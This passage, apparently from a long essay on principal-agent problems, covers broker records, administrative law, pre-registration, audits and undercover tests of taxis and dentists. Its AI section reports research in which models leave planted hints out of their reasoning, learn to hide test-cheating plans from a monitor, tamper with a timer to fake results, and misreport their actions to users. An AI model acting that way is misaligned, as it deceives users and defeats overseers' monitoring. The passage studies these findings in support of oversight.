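FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS*, published in December 2025, describes similar faults. Some firms told brokers to consider alternatives without explaining how, and some failed to follow up when a broker wrote the same rationale for very different customers. FINRA recommends using worksheets to compare costs and alternatives, and reviewing a sample of brokers' recommendations. It doesn't report how common the faults are. According to IRI (2025), a trade body for companies that sell retirement products, all the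 firms it studied now require brokers to document their rationale, which was not the case in 2015. IRI has an interest in showing that the industry has improved, and a requirement doesn't show how well brokers follow it.

Customers are poorly placed to check for themselves. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that investors may not read or understand disclosures of conflicts of interest. Its staff also made undercover calls to financial professionals and found that asking about conflicts did not always produce helpful answers.

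### Government agencies that must explain their choices

US administrative law imposes a stronger duty to explain decisions in writing. When a federal agency makes or repeals a rule, a court can strike down the decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency failed to consider an important alternative. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal safety standard required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency learned that manufacturers planned to comply almost entirely by installing belts that owners could permanently detach, so it doubted that the standard would save many lives and repealed it. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, an option that "not one sentence" of its explanation had discussed.

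The agency doesn't have to discuss every imaginable option, but the airbag was an obvious alternative because the existing standard already included it. The Court applied the same reasoning in 2020 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. The department had ended a programme that protected certain immigrants from deportation and gave them access to work permits and other benefits, without considering ending the benefits while keeping the protection.

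An agency has to give its reasons when it makes the decision. In the 2020 case, the Court refused to consider reasons the department added nine months later, because they could have been an attempt to justify a decision already made. This rule makes the record better evidence of what the agency weighed.

Courts check the record when someone with a legal stake in the decision sues. For most rules, the agency must first publish a proposal and invite comments, so opponents can put a neglected option on the record themselves. The agency then can't plausibly claim that it never heard of the option. The purchasing agent would be in the same position if supplier B could write to the company before it signed a contract with A.

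The record can still misstate the agency's motives. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. Courts rarely see such documents, and without them the official explanation would have looked adequate.

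Some evidence indicates that this kind of review changes decisions. After *State Farm*, the government issued a new rule in 1984 that led to automatic protection in most new cars. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back to agencies. The challengers had already won these cases in part, and the figure covers all kinds of legal error, not only neglected alternatives. Critics argue that fear of lawsuits makes agencies write enormous explanations or avoid making rules at all.

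Judges may also be more lenient in some areas. A 1970 law, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires agencies to study alternatives to major projects that would significantly affect the environment. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of such studies.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

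Scientists face a hidden-options problem when a researcher can analyse the same data in many ways and report only the analysis that worked. Suppose a drug has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test suggests an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only that result can't tell whether it came from the only test the researcher ran.

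*Pre-registration* deals with this by having researchers file a plan before they see the data. A full plan states the hypothesis, the sample size, the outcomes to measure and the statistical tests. A public registry stores it with a date. Readers can compare the plan with the published article and see whether the researcher departed from it, though it doesn't list every analysis the researcher later considers. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling the first patient.

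Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large, publicly funded US trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that the treatments had to improve on, so the requirement to declare outcomes may not explain the whole drop.

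Registries don't usually check whether researchers keep to their plans, and reviewers often don't either. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, examined 27 pre-registered studies published in *Psychological Science*. Twenty-five departed from their plans, and only one of those disclosed every departure. A departure may be sensible, but readers can't judge one they don't know about.

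The amount of detail also matters, because a vague plan leaves the researcher with almost as much discretion as no plan. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 16,000 test results from economics experiments for signs that researchers had searched for significant results. Registering a study made no clear difference by itself, but registering it with a detailed analysis plan reduced those signs.

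Some journals review a study's plan before the research begins and promise to publish the article whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of such articles in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap. But the promise also removes much of the reason to hide a disappointing analysis, because the researcher will be published either way.

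### An AI system's written reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text included every option and consideration that affected the answer, it would come close to a record of the considered options. Researchers test whether the text is this complete by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

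*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favors an option the model didn't choose the first time, such as C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

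Such hints often change a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tried six kinds on 12 reasoning models, and the average rate of changed answers ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an openly available model. It compared the model's *thinking text*, which many services don't show to users in full, with the answer that the user reads:

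| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking text mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking text omits the hint** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Models mentioned the hint in their thinking text in about 88% of cases, but in their answers in only 33%. Even when a model mentioned the hint in its thinking, it left it out of the answer 63% of the time. Someone who can read the thinking text therefore has a much better record than an ordinary user, though still an incomplete one.

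The 88% figure may be too high, because the researchers counted keywords. As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out, a model may mention a hint only when it checks its finished answer, without saying that the hint affected that answer. That paper uses another AI model to judge the text instead of counting keywords. Results also vary a lot between models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

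*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short explanation has to leave things out, and the steps it does include may be genuine. This is a fair objection to calling every omission deceptive. But a principal who wants to know why the agent chose one option over another can't learn that from a record that omits the deciding influence, whatever the reason for the omission.

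In these tests, the researchers know about the hint because they planted it, just as a company might know that supplier B exists. A user who doesn't know what could have influenced the model can't tell whether it left something out or had nothing to mention. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning its models' misconduct had become harder to detect from their written reasoning.

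Penalising an agent for the plans it writes down can make the record less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used an AI monitor to read the reasoning of a model that was learning to write code. The monitor caught many cases in which the model planned to cheat on the tests. When the researchers penalised the model for such plans during training, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

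### Confessions

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by separating the report from the work. After the model answers, it receives a request for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, reports whether it complied with the letter and spirit of each, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, another AI model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the original answer, so training gives no direct incentive to hide it.

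In one test, the researchers asked for code that ran impossibly fast. The model tampered with the timer so that its code appeared to meet the target, then reported this in its confession.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 4.4 out of every 20 violations, or 22%. A user deciding how far to trust a clean confession needs both the overall rate and the share of violations left unconfessed.

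OpenAI attributes many of the missed confessions to the model not realising that it had done anything wrong, which no incentive for honesty can fix. The training also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to get a good honesty score. If the scoring model fails to detect a false confession, it will reward the lie, and a principal most needs a confession when nobody else has noticed an elaborate deception. The researchers found that training improved honesty only modestly.

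Related methods have had encouraging results. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple factual mistakes, and they remained more honest in a quite different test, where they were instructed to pursue a hidden goal. Questioning them identified hidden goals with an F1 score of 0.98 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while they were acting deceptively. These agents carried out fewer undetected attacks than agents watched by a separate monitor of similar ability.

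Both studies mostly tested misconduct that the researchers had told the models to commit. A model that follows an instruction to misbehave may be more likely to admit it than one that has learned on its own to hide misconduct. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not tell users accurately what it had done, which suggests that honest self-reports remain difficult for the most capable systems.

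### When being watched changes the choice

Asking an agent for a record can also affect what she chooses. Holmström's informativeness principle implies that more information about the agent never hurts a principal who can write it into the contract. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studies agents motivated by reputation rather than by such a contract, and finds that their principal can be better off not seeing what they do.

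We can restate his numerical example in terms of fund managers. Half of them are able, and stocks are equally likely to rise or fall. An able manager always recognises a stock that is about to rise, but his forecast for a stock that is about to fall is no better than a guess. The others always guess. No manager knows which type he is, and each wants the investor to think he is able.

If the investor sees only whether the manager was right, a success raises the probability that he is able to 60% and a failure lowers it to 40%. The manager therefore does best by following his forecast, and he is right 5/8 of the time.

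Now suppose the investor also sees whether the manager bought or sold. If the investor expects managers to follow their forecasts, the probability that a manager is able becomes:

| | Stock rises | Stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager bought** | 67% | 50% |
| **Manager sold** | 0% | 50% |

Buying looks better than selling if the stock rises and no worse if it falls, so a manager who expects a fall will buy anyway. Managers then ignore their forecasts, so they are right only half the time and the investor learns nothing about which of them are skilled.

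Seeing the manager's choice does no harm if neither forecast is much better evidence of ability than the other. In this example, the investor benefits from seeing the choice if able managers can recognise a falling stock at least 75% of the time, because a manager who expects a fall is then confident enough in his forecast to act on it.

Prat mentions a 1992 comparison by Lakonishok and colleagues that fits his theory. US pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, although professional investors monitored the pension funds closely and asked managers to explain their strategies. Mutual fund investors typically looked only at yearly returns. Lakonishok and colleagues suggested close monitoring as only one of several explanations, so the comparison is weak evidence for the theory.

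The objection also applies to records of alternatives, though Prat doesn't discuss them. Under the SEC staff's advice, a broker has more reason to document a recommendation that looks odd for the customer, so a conventional one is less trouble even when the odd one is better. Conformity is a greater danger when the agent's knowledge consists of experience or intuition that she can't document. Prat's managers have no way to show why they expect a stock to fall, whereas a purchasing agent who prefers an unfamiliar supplier can attach its quote and delivery record for the company to check.

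Prat also finds that seeing more of an agent's choices does less harm when principals can see the consequences. An agent who ignores his own knowledge is more likely to fail, and a visible failure damages his reputation. Prat therefore recommends against revealing a decision before people can observe its results. He notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom-of-information law, doesn't release information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

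A company could follow this advice by having its purchasing agent file a sealed list of the suppliers she considered, and opening the list only after seeing how the chosen supplier performs. The company would lose the chance to spot a better supplier before signing the contract. It would also have to resist opening the list early, which may be difficult because Prat shows that looking afterwards tends to benefit the principal most in the cases where the agent's expectation of being watched does the most harm.

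## Random audits and costly inspection

An agent who hides supplier B can also leave it off any list she signs. The company can make this risky with *audits*, costly inspections that reveal facts the agent knows and the company doesn't. For example, it could phone every supplier in the trade and ask who could have taken the order that week. Doing this for every proposal would use up much of what the company saves by delegating, but it only has to audit often enough that hiding B isn't worth the risk.

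### How often to audit

Suppose an audit always establishes whether B was available, and an agent who hid B gets nothing if the company finds out. The company never needs to audit a proposal of B, because it can't hope for anything better. If it audits proposals of A with probability p, hiding B earns the agent 9(1 − p) on average, while proposing B earns her 7. She gains nothing by hiding B as long as

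9(1 − p) ≤ 7, or p ≥ 2/9.

Even a selfish agent then proposes A only when B is unavailable, which happens 30% of the time. The company therefore audits 0.3 × 2/9, or about 6.7%, of all jobs. If each audit costs k, the company averages 73 − k/15 per job. The best approval rule yields 72.3, so auditing is better if an audit costs less than 10.

This limit equals the value of a contract with A. Under either rule, the company can accept A unchecked at most 7/9 of the time. The rest of the time, the approval rule rejects A and loses a contract worth 10, while the audit rule pays for an audit and then accepts A.

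The calculation assumes that the company can enforce the penalty, that the audit is accurate, and that the company carries out the audits it announces.

How often the company must audit depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the agent would also lose a job worth 91 to her, auditing 2% of A-proposals would be enough. If the company could take back only half of the 9 she gained by hiding B, it would have to audit 44%. If she could keep more than 7 of that 9, no amount of auditing would deter her.

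A less accurate audit also has to be more frequent. If it finds B only half the time when B was available, the company must audit 4/9 of A-proposals. A cheap, unreliable audit can still be the better choice. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite average costs in the United States of $6,418 for a face-to-face tax audit and $564 for an audit by correspondence. Suppose the company could buy either kind of audit at these prices, and the cheaper one found B only a quarter of the time when B was available. The company would need to audit 8/9 of A-proposals, at an average cost of $501 per proposal. Auditing 2/9 of them with the expensive kind would cost an average of $1,426 per proposal, even if it never missed B.

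False accusations are harder to correct. If the audits deter all concealment, every agent whom an audit seems to catch is innocent. The facts may also be disputable. Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988), in *Randomness in Tax Enforcement*, treat a tax auditor's assessment of income as uncertain, because the details of the tax code are vague and auditors' judgements vary. Whether B was "available" could be just as disputable if B might have delivered a few days late.

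### Fixed audits and random audits

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) works out when a contract should call for an audit. In one version of the model, an investor finances a firm whose project has an uncertain return. Only the firm observes the return, but it can pay for a verification that reveals the return to the investor without error. The two sides agree in advance which returns the firm will verify and how much it will pay the investor in each case.

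The payment must be the same for every unverified return, since the firm would otherwise claim whichever return required the smallest payment. The firm must also be willing to ask for verification when the contract calls for it, so its payment after verification plus the cost of verification must be less than the fixed payment. Townsend shows that the best contract requires verification only for returns below some cut-off. It resembles an ordinary loan, in which the firm pays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy and opens its books. Insurance policies with a deductible follow the same logic, because small losses aren't worth the cost of verifying.

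A company that applied Townsend's contracts to its purchasing agent would treat A as the bad outcome and audit every proposal of it. That would mean auditing 30% of jobs, which would beat the approval rule only if an audit cost less than about 2.2. The contracts do worse here because they either always verify a given outcome or never do. Townsend shows in the same paper that verifying at random can be better for both sides, and calls this a major criticism of the fixed scheme.

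Border and Sobel (1987) developed the case for random audits in *Samurai Accountant*. Their principal could be a tax office that knows how wealth is distributed but not how much a particular person has. For each level of wealth a person might report, the office announces the tax due, the probability of an audit, and what the person will pay after an audit. In the most efficient schemes, the office audits lower reports more often and never audits the highest.

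They also find that people who told the truth should get a rebate after an audit. Suppose the office wants to collect 40 on average from people who have 50, and 60 from people who have 100. It could charge 40 to everyone who reports 50. A rich person who makes that report keeps 60 if there is no audit and loses everything if there is one, so the office has to audit a third of these reports to make lying no better than paying 60. Or it could charge 50 to everyone who reports 50 and refund all of it if an audit confirms the report. It then needs to audit only a fifth of these reports. Honest poor people still pay 40 on average, and a rich person who lies keeps 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average.

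This works in theory because Border and Sobel assume that people care only about their average wealth. A real taxpayer would object to losing everything four years out of five. Border and Sobel also assume that audits are error-free, that nobody can pay more than they own and that the office never makes a net payment to anyone. Without a cap on penalties, the office could audit almost nobody and rely on an enormous fine, much as Saunders proposes for the plagiarising AI system. Border and Sobel rule this out partly because courts limit punishments. The office could also offer honest people a tiny chance of a huge prize if rewards were not capped.

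### Carrying out the announced audits

Like the approval rules, a policy of random audits gives the principal a reason to break it. Border and Sobel point out that when everyone reports truthfully, the tax office already knows what an audit will find. If it skips the audit, it saves both the cost of auditing and the rebate it would have to pay afterward.

A company that can't commit to audits in advance has to tolerate some concealment. Suppose an audit costs 5, and the company gains 90 by signing with B if the audit finds that B was available. The company will audit only if it expects at least one in 18 A-proposals to conceal B. In equilibrium, the agent hides B about 2.5% of the time when it is available, and the company audits 2/9 of A-proposals. The company's average payoff is about 71.4, compared with 72.7 if it could commit to its audits.

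One solution is to put someone else in charge of the audits. In *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989), a government delegates its tax audits to a manager and bases the manager's rewards on public totals. This achieves as much as full commitment would. A government that keeps control of the audits and commits only to the same totals does worse.

### Inspecting the proposed option

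So far, the company could see a proposed supplier's value and had to pay only to learn about the others. But agents can often exaggerate the proposal's value too. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, the principal knows how likely each option is to have a given value but must pay to find out its actual value. The agent knows all the values and may lie about them, and the principal doesn't know what the agent wants. The principal can inspect the proposed option, inspect others, or take an option without inspecting anything.

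The paper's mechanism picks one of two plans in advance. In the first, the principal asks the agent for a proposal, inspects it, and accepts it if its value minus the inspection cost meets a threshold. In the second, the principal ignores the agent and takes the option with the highest average value without inspecting it. If consulting the agent is free, choosing the plan with the higher guaranteed value yields at least a third as much as the best possible mechanism.

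To see why, let a be the highest average value of any option. Let b be what the principal would get on average if an honest adviser pointed it to the best option after inspection costs and it paid for that one inspection. The paper proves that no mechanism can guarantee more than a + b, whatever the agent's preferences. Choosing blindly yields a, and inspecting the proposal yields at least b/2, by Kleinberg and Kleinberg's argument with the inspection costs subtracted. If M is the larger of a and b/2, then

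a + b ≤ M + 2M = 3M.

The principal needs the option of choosing blindly because inspection can cost too much. Suppose a company is choosing among ten suppliers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and inspecting one costs 100. Inspecting the proposed supplier can never produce a net gain, but picking one blindly yields 50 on average.

Inspecting options without the agent's help can be just as wasteful. If each of 100 suppliers has a 1% chance of being worth 100 to a company and is otherwise worthless, and each inspection costs 1, the company gains nothing on average by inspecting them on its own. There is a 63% chance that at least one supplier is good. When there is one, an agent can point to it and the company can confirm it with a single inspection, so the company gains about 63 on average after paying for the inspection.

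Sometimes the principal should inspect options the agent didn't propose. Suppose two options are free to inspect, and each has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worthless. A third is always worth 1 but costs 1 to inspect. A principal who inspects only the agent's proposal gets at most 1.9 on average. A principal who inspects the first two, and takes the third without inspecting it if both are worthless, gets 2.71 on average.

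These results cover only mechanisms that don't randomise, and the paper leaves random inspection as an open problem. The omission could be serious, since in the supplier example random audits cost the company less than a quarter as much as auditing every proposal of A. The guarantee also weakens if consulting the agent is costly.

### Checking whether the agent learned the facts

An audit can examine the agent's work instead of the options. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives the example of a visa officer who must read each application carefully to learn whether the applicant qualifies. Reading takes effort, and the officer may be prejudiced for or against some applicants. The immigration authority can audit the file and the officer's written reasons. An officer who guessed has no evidence to show, so he fails the audit even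 if he guessed correctly. The audit therefore tests diligence directly and shows whether the decision matched what the officer learned.

The officer's wage is fixed, so the authority can influence him only through audits, his workload and the threat of dismissal. In the simplest case, an officer without prejudice reads the file if

v × V ≥ c,

where v is the chance of an audit, V is what keeping the job after passing one is worth to him today, and c is the cost of the effort. If c is 1 and V is 20, the authority has to audit 5% of his decisions. If it promises him a lighter workload after he passes, and this raises V to 25, it needs to audit only 4%.

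The promise also lets the authority audit less in earlier periods, so the savings accumulate. Ahmadzadeh proves that the authority should always use a lighter workload to some extent, however cheap audits are and however much harm careless decisions do. The cheaper audits are, the more of them the officer should have to pass before getting a lighter workload.

If the officer is prejudiced, the authority should audit the decision he favours more often than the other. As he passes audits, the authority can audit him less and may eventually stop checking the decision he dislikes. If his prejudice is strong compared with the effort of reading the files, the best policy also punishes him for making the favoured decision when no audit confirms it. After enough of these decisions, he loses his job, even though he has read every file and decided correctly. This threat reduces the number of audits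 needed, but it would be hard to justify to the officer.

In the model, an officer who hasn't done the work can't fake the evidence. In practice, he might guess and then write plausible reasons. Dated quotes from several suppliers would be better evidence that a purchasing agent had searched before choosing, because she couldn't easily produce them afterwards.

### Evaluation partway through the job

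A principal can also split a job into stages and evaluate the agent before delegating the next stage. *Delegation and Interim Performance Evaluation* (Schütte and Wichardt, 2013) studies a two-stage project whose agent may be loyal or biased. Suppose at each stage a loyal agent's choice is worth 100 to the principal and a biased agent's preferred choice is worth nothing. The principal can get 50 by choosing for itself. Without an evaluation, the principal should delegate only if the agent is at least 50% likely to be loyal.

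If the principal privately observes the first choice before deciding who makes the second, it can delegate to less trustworthy agents. A biased agent who cares a lot about the first choice will take his favourite and reveal his bias, and the principal then makes the second choice itself. Delegation is now worthwhile if the agent is at least 33% likely to be loyal. At 33%, the principal expects 33 from the first stage and 67 from the second, the same total as if it made both choices itself.

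If the biased agent loses less by imitating a loyal one than by losing control of the second stage, he will at least sometimes make the loyal choice in the first. The required probability of loyalty then falls to 25%. In general, if the principal needs a probability of η without an evaluation, it needs η/(2 − η) when biased agents reveal themselves and only η² when they have this incentive to imitate. The principal therefore gains more from getting biased agents to behave well at the first stage than from finding out who they are.

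However, an evaluation can improve behaviour without helping the principal tell loyal agents from biased ones. If the principal already thinks the agent is more than 50% likely to be loyal, and a biased agent loses little by imitating a loyal one, he always does so at the first stage and then chooses the option he prefers at the second. With more stages, he has an incentive to keep imitating until the final one. The principal therefore can't rely much on a good record to predict the last decision, when the agent has no further authority to gain.

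Publishing the evaluation strengthens the incentive to imitate loyal agents, because an agent who appears loyal can earn a higher wage elsewhere. The principal must then match that wage, so it may prefer to keep the result private.

Schütte and Wichardt assume that the principal can recognise a loyal choice. The company in the supplier example can't, because both loyal and selfish agents sometimes propose A. The company could split a large order in two and audit the smaller part before letting the agent handle the rest.

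### Delegating without checks

People often delegate without any of these checks. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when this is rational for a principal who is unsure what the agent believes and wants. They consider the agent's *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), its *alignment* with the principal's values, and its *reach* (the options it has that the principal may lack).

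Being willing to delegate any decision at all is extremely demanding. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, the principal must *totally trust* its beliefs, so that for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

For example, if the company learns that its agent expects a supplier to save it at least $1,000, the company must then expect to save at least that much too. If the principal and agent may have different values, the principal must also share the agent's preferences between possible acts once it learns what the agent believes and wants.

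Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, because accuracy can make up for some misalignment. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. The average is 2, so she always opens it. Her average loss from mistakes is 1.67, counting missed gains as losses. Bob learns one of the values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared Alice's preferences, letting him decide would reduce her average loss to 1.33. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Letting him decide therefore raises her average loss to 1.75, so she does slightly better by deciding for herself.

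Reach can also justify delegation. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two safe gambles in addition to Alice's three risky ones. Alice scores 0.11 and Bob scores 1.57, where the score is the gains from correct decisions minus the losses from mistakes. She could pay him a fee smaller than the difference and still be better off. Reach can also be harmful if it gives the agent access to much worse options.

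The supplier example shows how checks reduce the need for trust. Suppose the company could get 45 on average by searching on its own. An unchecked agent yields 73 if she is loyal and 10 if she is selfish, so the company should delegate only if she is at least 56% likely to be loyal. With audits that cost 5 each, it gets 72.7 from either kind of agent, provided she looks for B. Delegating without audits is then better than auditing only if the chance that she is selfish is below about 0.5%.

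A principal may have little basis for such a probability. Herrmann and colleagues suggest it could delegate repeatedly and learn from the results which agents serve it best, but they acknowledge that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

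## Test cases and comparisons across many decisions

An auditor has to try to find out afterwards whether supplier B was available. The company could instead ask B to send the purchasing agent a quote during an ordinary job, so that it already knows B is available, and then see what she proposes. This is a *planted test*, a task that the agent believes is real and for which the checker already knows the right answer.

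If she proposes A, the company knows that she passed over B, and it may also learn why. She may never have looked at B, even though it was available. But if the company's mail server shows that she opened B's quote, she can't say that she never saw it.

Planted tests are also much better than results at catching occasional disloyalty. A principal with only noisy results needed roughly 9,900 tasks for an 80% chance of catching an agent who was disloyal on one task in ten. If an agent hides B one time in ten, each planted test has a 10% chance of catching her, so 16 tests catch her with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. This assumes that a loyal agent never fails a test and that nobody can tell the tests from real jobs.

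### Taxis, financial advisers and dentists

Economists have often used planted tests to study *credence goods*, which are goods and services whose buyers can't tell, even afterwards, what they needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts them with petrol, whose qualities everyone knows, clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Someone who pays for new brakes finds out that the car stops, but not whether the old brakes would have lasted another two years. The mechanic can do too much work (*overtreatment*), do too little (*undertreatment*), or charge for work he never did (*overcharging*).

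Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, tested taxi drivers in Athens. According to Balafoutas's summary, *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013), five people posing as passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes. They travelled in groups of three, leaving one after another from the same place for the same destination. One passenger just named the destination in Greek. Another did the same but added that he didn't know the city. The third said this in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either. Each carried a hidden GPS recorder, so the researchers could measure detours and calculate the correct fare for the distance.

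Drivers hardly ever took apparent locals on detours. Detours were about twice as long on average for passengers who said they didn't know the city. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the English speakers and around 5% of the others. Most drivers, however, took a sensible route and charged the right fare.

Taxi rides suit this kind of test because a bad result has few innocent explanations. A mechanic may replace a part too early out of caution, and Balafoutas and colleagues note that an earlier undercover study of car repairs could not rule out incompetence. A long detour, by contrast, rarely benefits the passenger. The drivers also kept whatever they gained by cheating, since they either owned their taxis or leased them for a fixed fee.

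The three rides resemble the matched runs that could expose an agent who chooses a courier to earn herself reward points. The trip and the traffic were nearly the same each time, and only the driver's impression of the passenger changed. But the three passengers had different drivers, so the comparison shows how drivers behave on average but doesn't identify which ones cheat.

Small samples can also mislead. In a 2011 version of the study with 174 rides, passengers in suits seemed to suffer more fraud than those in casual clothes. With twice as many rides, the researchers found no clear effect of apparent income. *The effect of priming on fraud* later used the same method in Vienna with 40 testers and 600 rides.

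In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained testers took investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that suited the advisers' financial interests, such as buying whatever had recently gone up. Others, such as index funds with very low fees, ran against those interests. The advisers often encouraged the mistakes that suited them. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees to testers who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

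Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, tested individual dentists against a known right answer. They drew 180 dentists at random from the 865 in the Swiss canton of Zurich and sent the same patient, with the same x-ray, to each one. He had slight decay in the enamel between two teeth, which Swiss guidelines say dentists should not fill. Four dentists working with the researchers each concluded independently that he needed no treatment. Of the 180 dentists tested, 50 (28%) recommended at least one filling, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550).

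Dentists who wanted to treat the patient proposed between one and six fillings, and their estimates listed 13 different teeth. This variation looks partly like poor diagnosis, although the four reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error. Dentists with free appointments were more likely to recommend a filling, and each extra day of waiting time reduced the chance by more than a percentage point. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that dentists with spare capacity are more likely to provide unnecessary treatment. But less skilled dentists may also attract fewer patients, so we can't tell from waiting times whether the problem was greed or incompetence.

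In half the visits, the patient mentioned that he had sent his x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. This did not significantly change the rate of unneeded fillings. The prospect of a second opinion may be too weak a check to change what an expert recommends.

A better way to isolate the motive is to remove the agent's reward. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a study by Lu (2014) in which test patients visited doctors in Chinese hospitals. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for patients with insurance than for those without, but only when they received kickbacks on the drugs. If the doctors had simply believed that insured patients should have better drugs, they would have prescribed them without kickbacks too.

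Planted tests can take a lot of work to prepare. To find their patient, Gottschalk and colleagues sent more than 6,000 emails, interviewed candidates and trained the one they chose on five other dentists. They also couldn't test for undertreatment, because a patient who needed a filling would have had to go without it during the study. The 28% applies to one patient's mouth, so it doesn't mean that 28% of fillings in Zurich are unnecessary.

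### What agents choose for themselves

A checker who can't plant a test may be able to compare what agents do for clients with what they do for themselves. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) makes this comparison for estate agents in the Chicago suburbs. An agent who receives 1.5% of the sale price earns only $150 by holding out for another $10,000, and she may have to work longer to get it. If the home is her own, she keeps nearly all of the $10,000.

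Real estate agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more than comparable homes and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. This suggests that agents persuade clients to accept offers the agents would refuse for their own homes. The difference could also arise because agents keep their homes in better condition or can wait longer for a buyer. However, it was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage over their clients, which is harder to explain by upkeep or patience.

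A Swiss study cited by Balafoutas and colleagues makes a similar comparison in medicine. It found that ordinary people were about a third more likely than doctors or their family members to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier than other people, so this evidence is weaker than that from the house sales.

Agents sometimes make the same bad decisions for themselves as for their clients. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied the personal investments of Canadian advisers. The advisers traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive, actively managed funds, much as their clients did on their advice. They also performed similarly to their clients, earning roughly 3% a year less than they should have for the risks they took.

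The advisers probably believed in the funds they sold. An adviser who knew that these funds were poor and sold them only for the commission would presumably keep her own money elsewhere. She might hold them to reassure her clients, but the advisers went on investing in the same way after they left the industry. An adviser who recommends what she mistakenly thinks is best is loyal by the definition used here. Disclosing her commission or threatening her with penalties for disloyalty would not correct her mistake.

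The testers in *The Market for Financial Advice* could not have discovered this, because sincere and cynical advisers would have recommended the same funds. But the two studies took place in different countries and may not describe the same kind of adviser. A sincere belief can also stem from self-interest, if firms prefer to hire people who think expensive funds are worth the money.

This method works only if the agent makes the same kind of decision for herself. A purchasing agent doesn't buy packaging by the truckload for her own use, and an AI agent has no savings to invest. With an AI agent, the principal can provide the comparison by making the same decisions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received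 a person's choices, and another received only the written instructions. The person and both copies then chose from 13 new pairs of lotteries.

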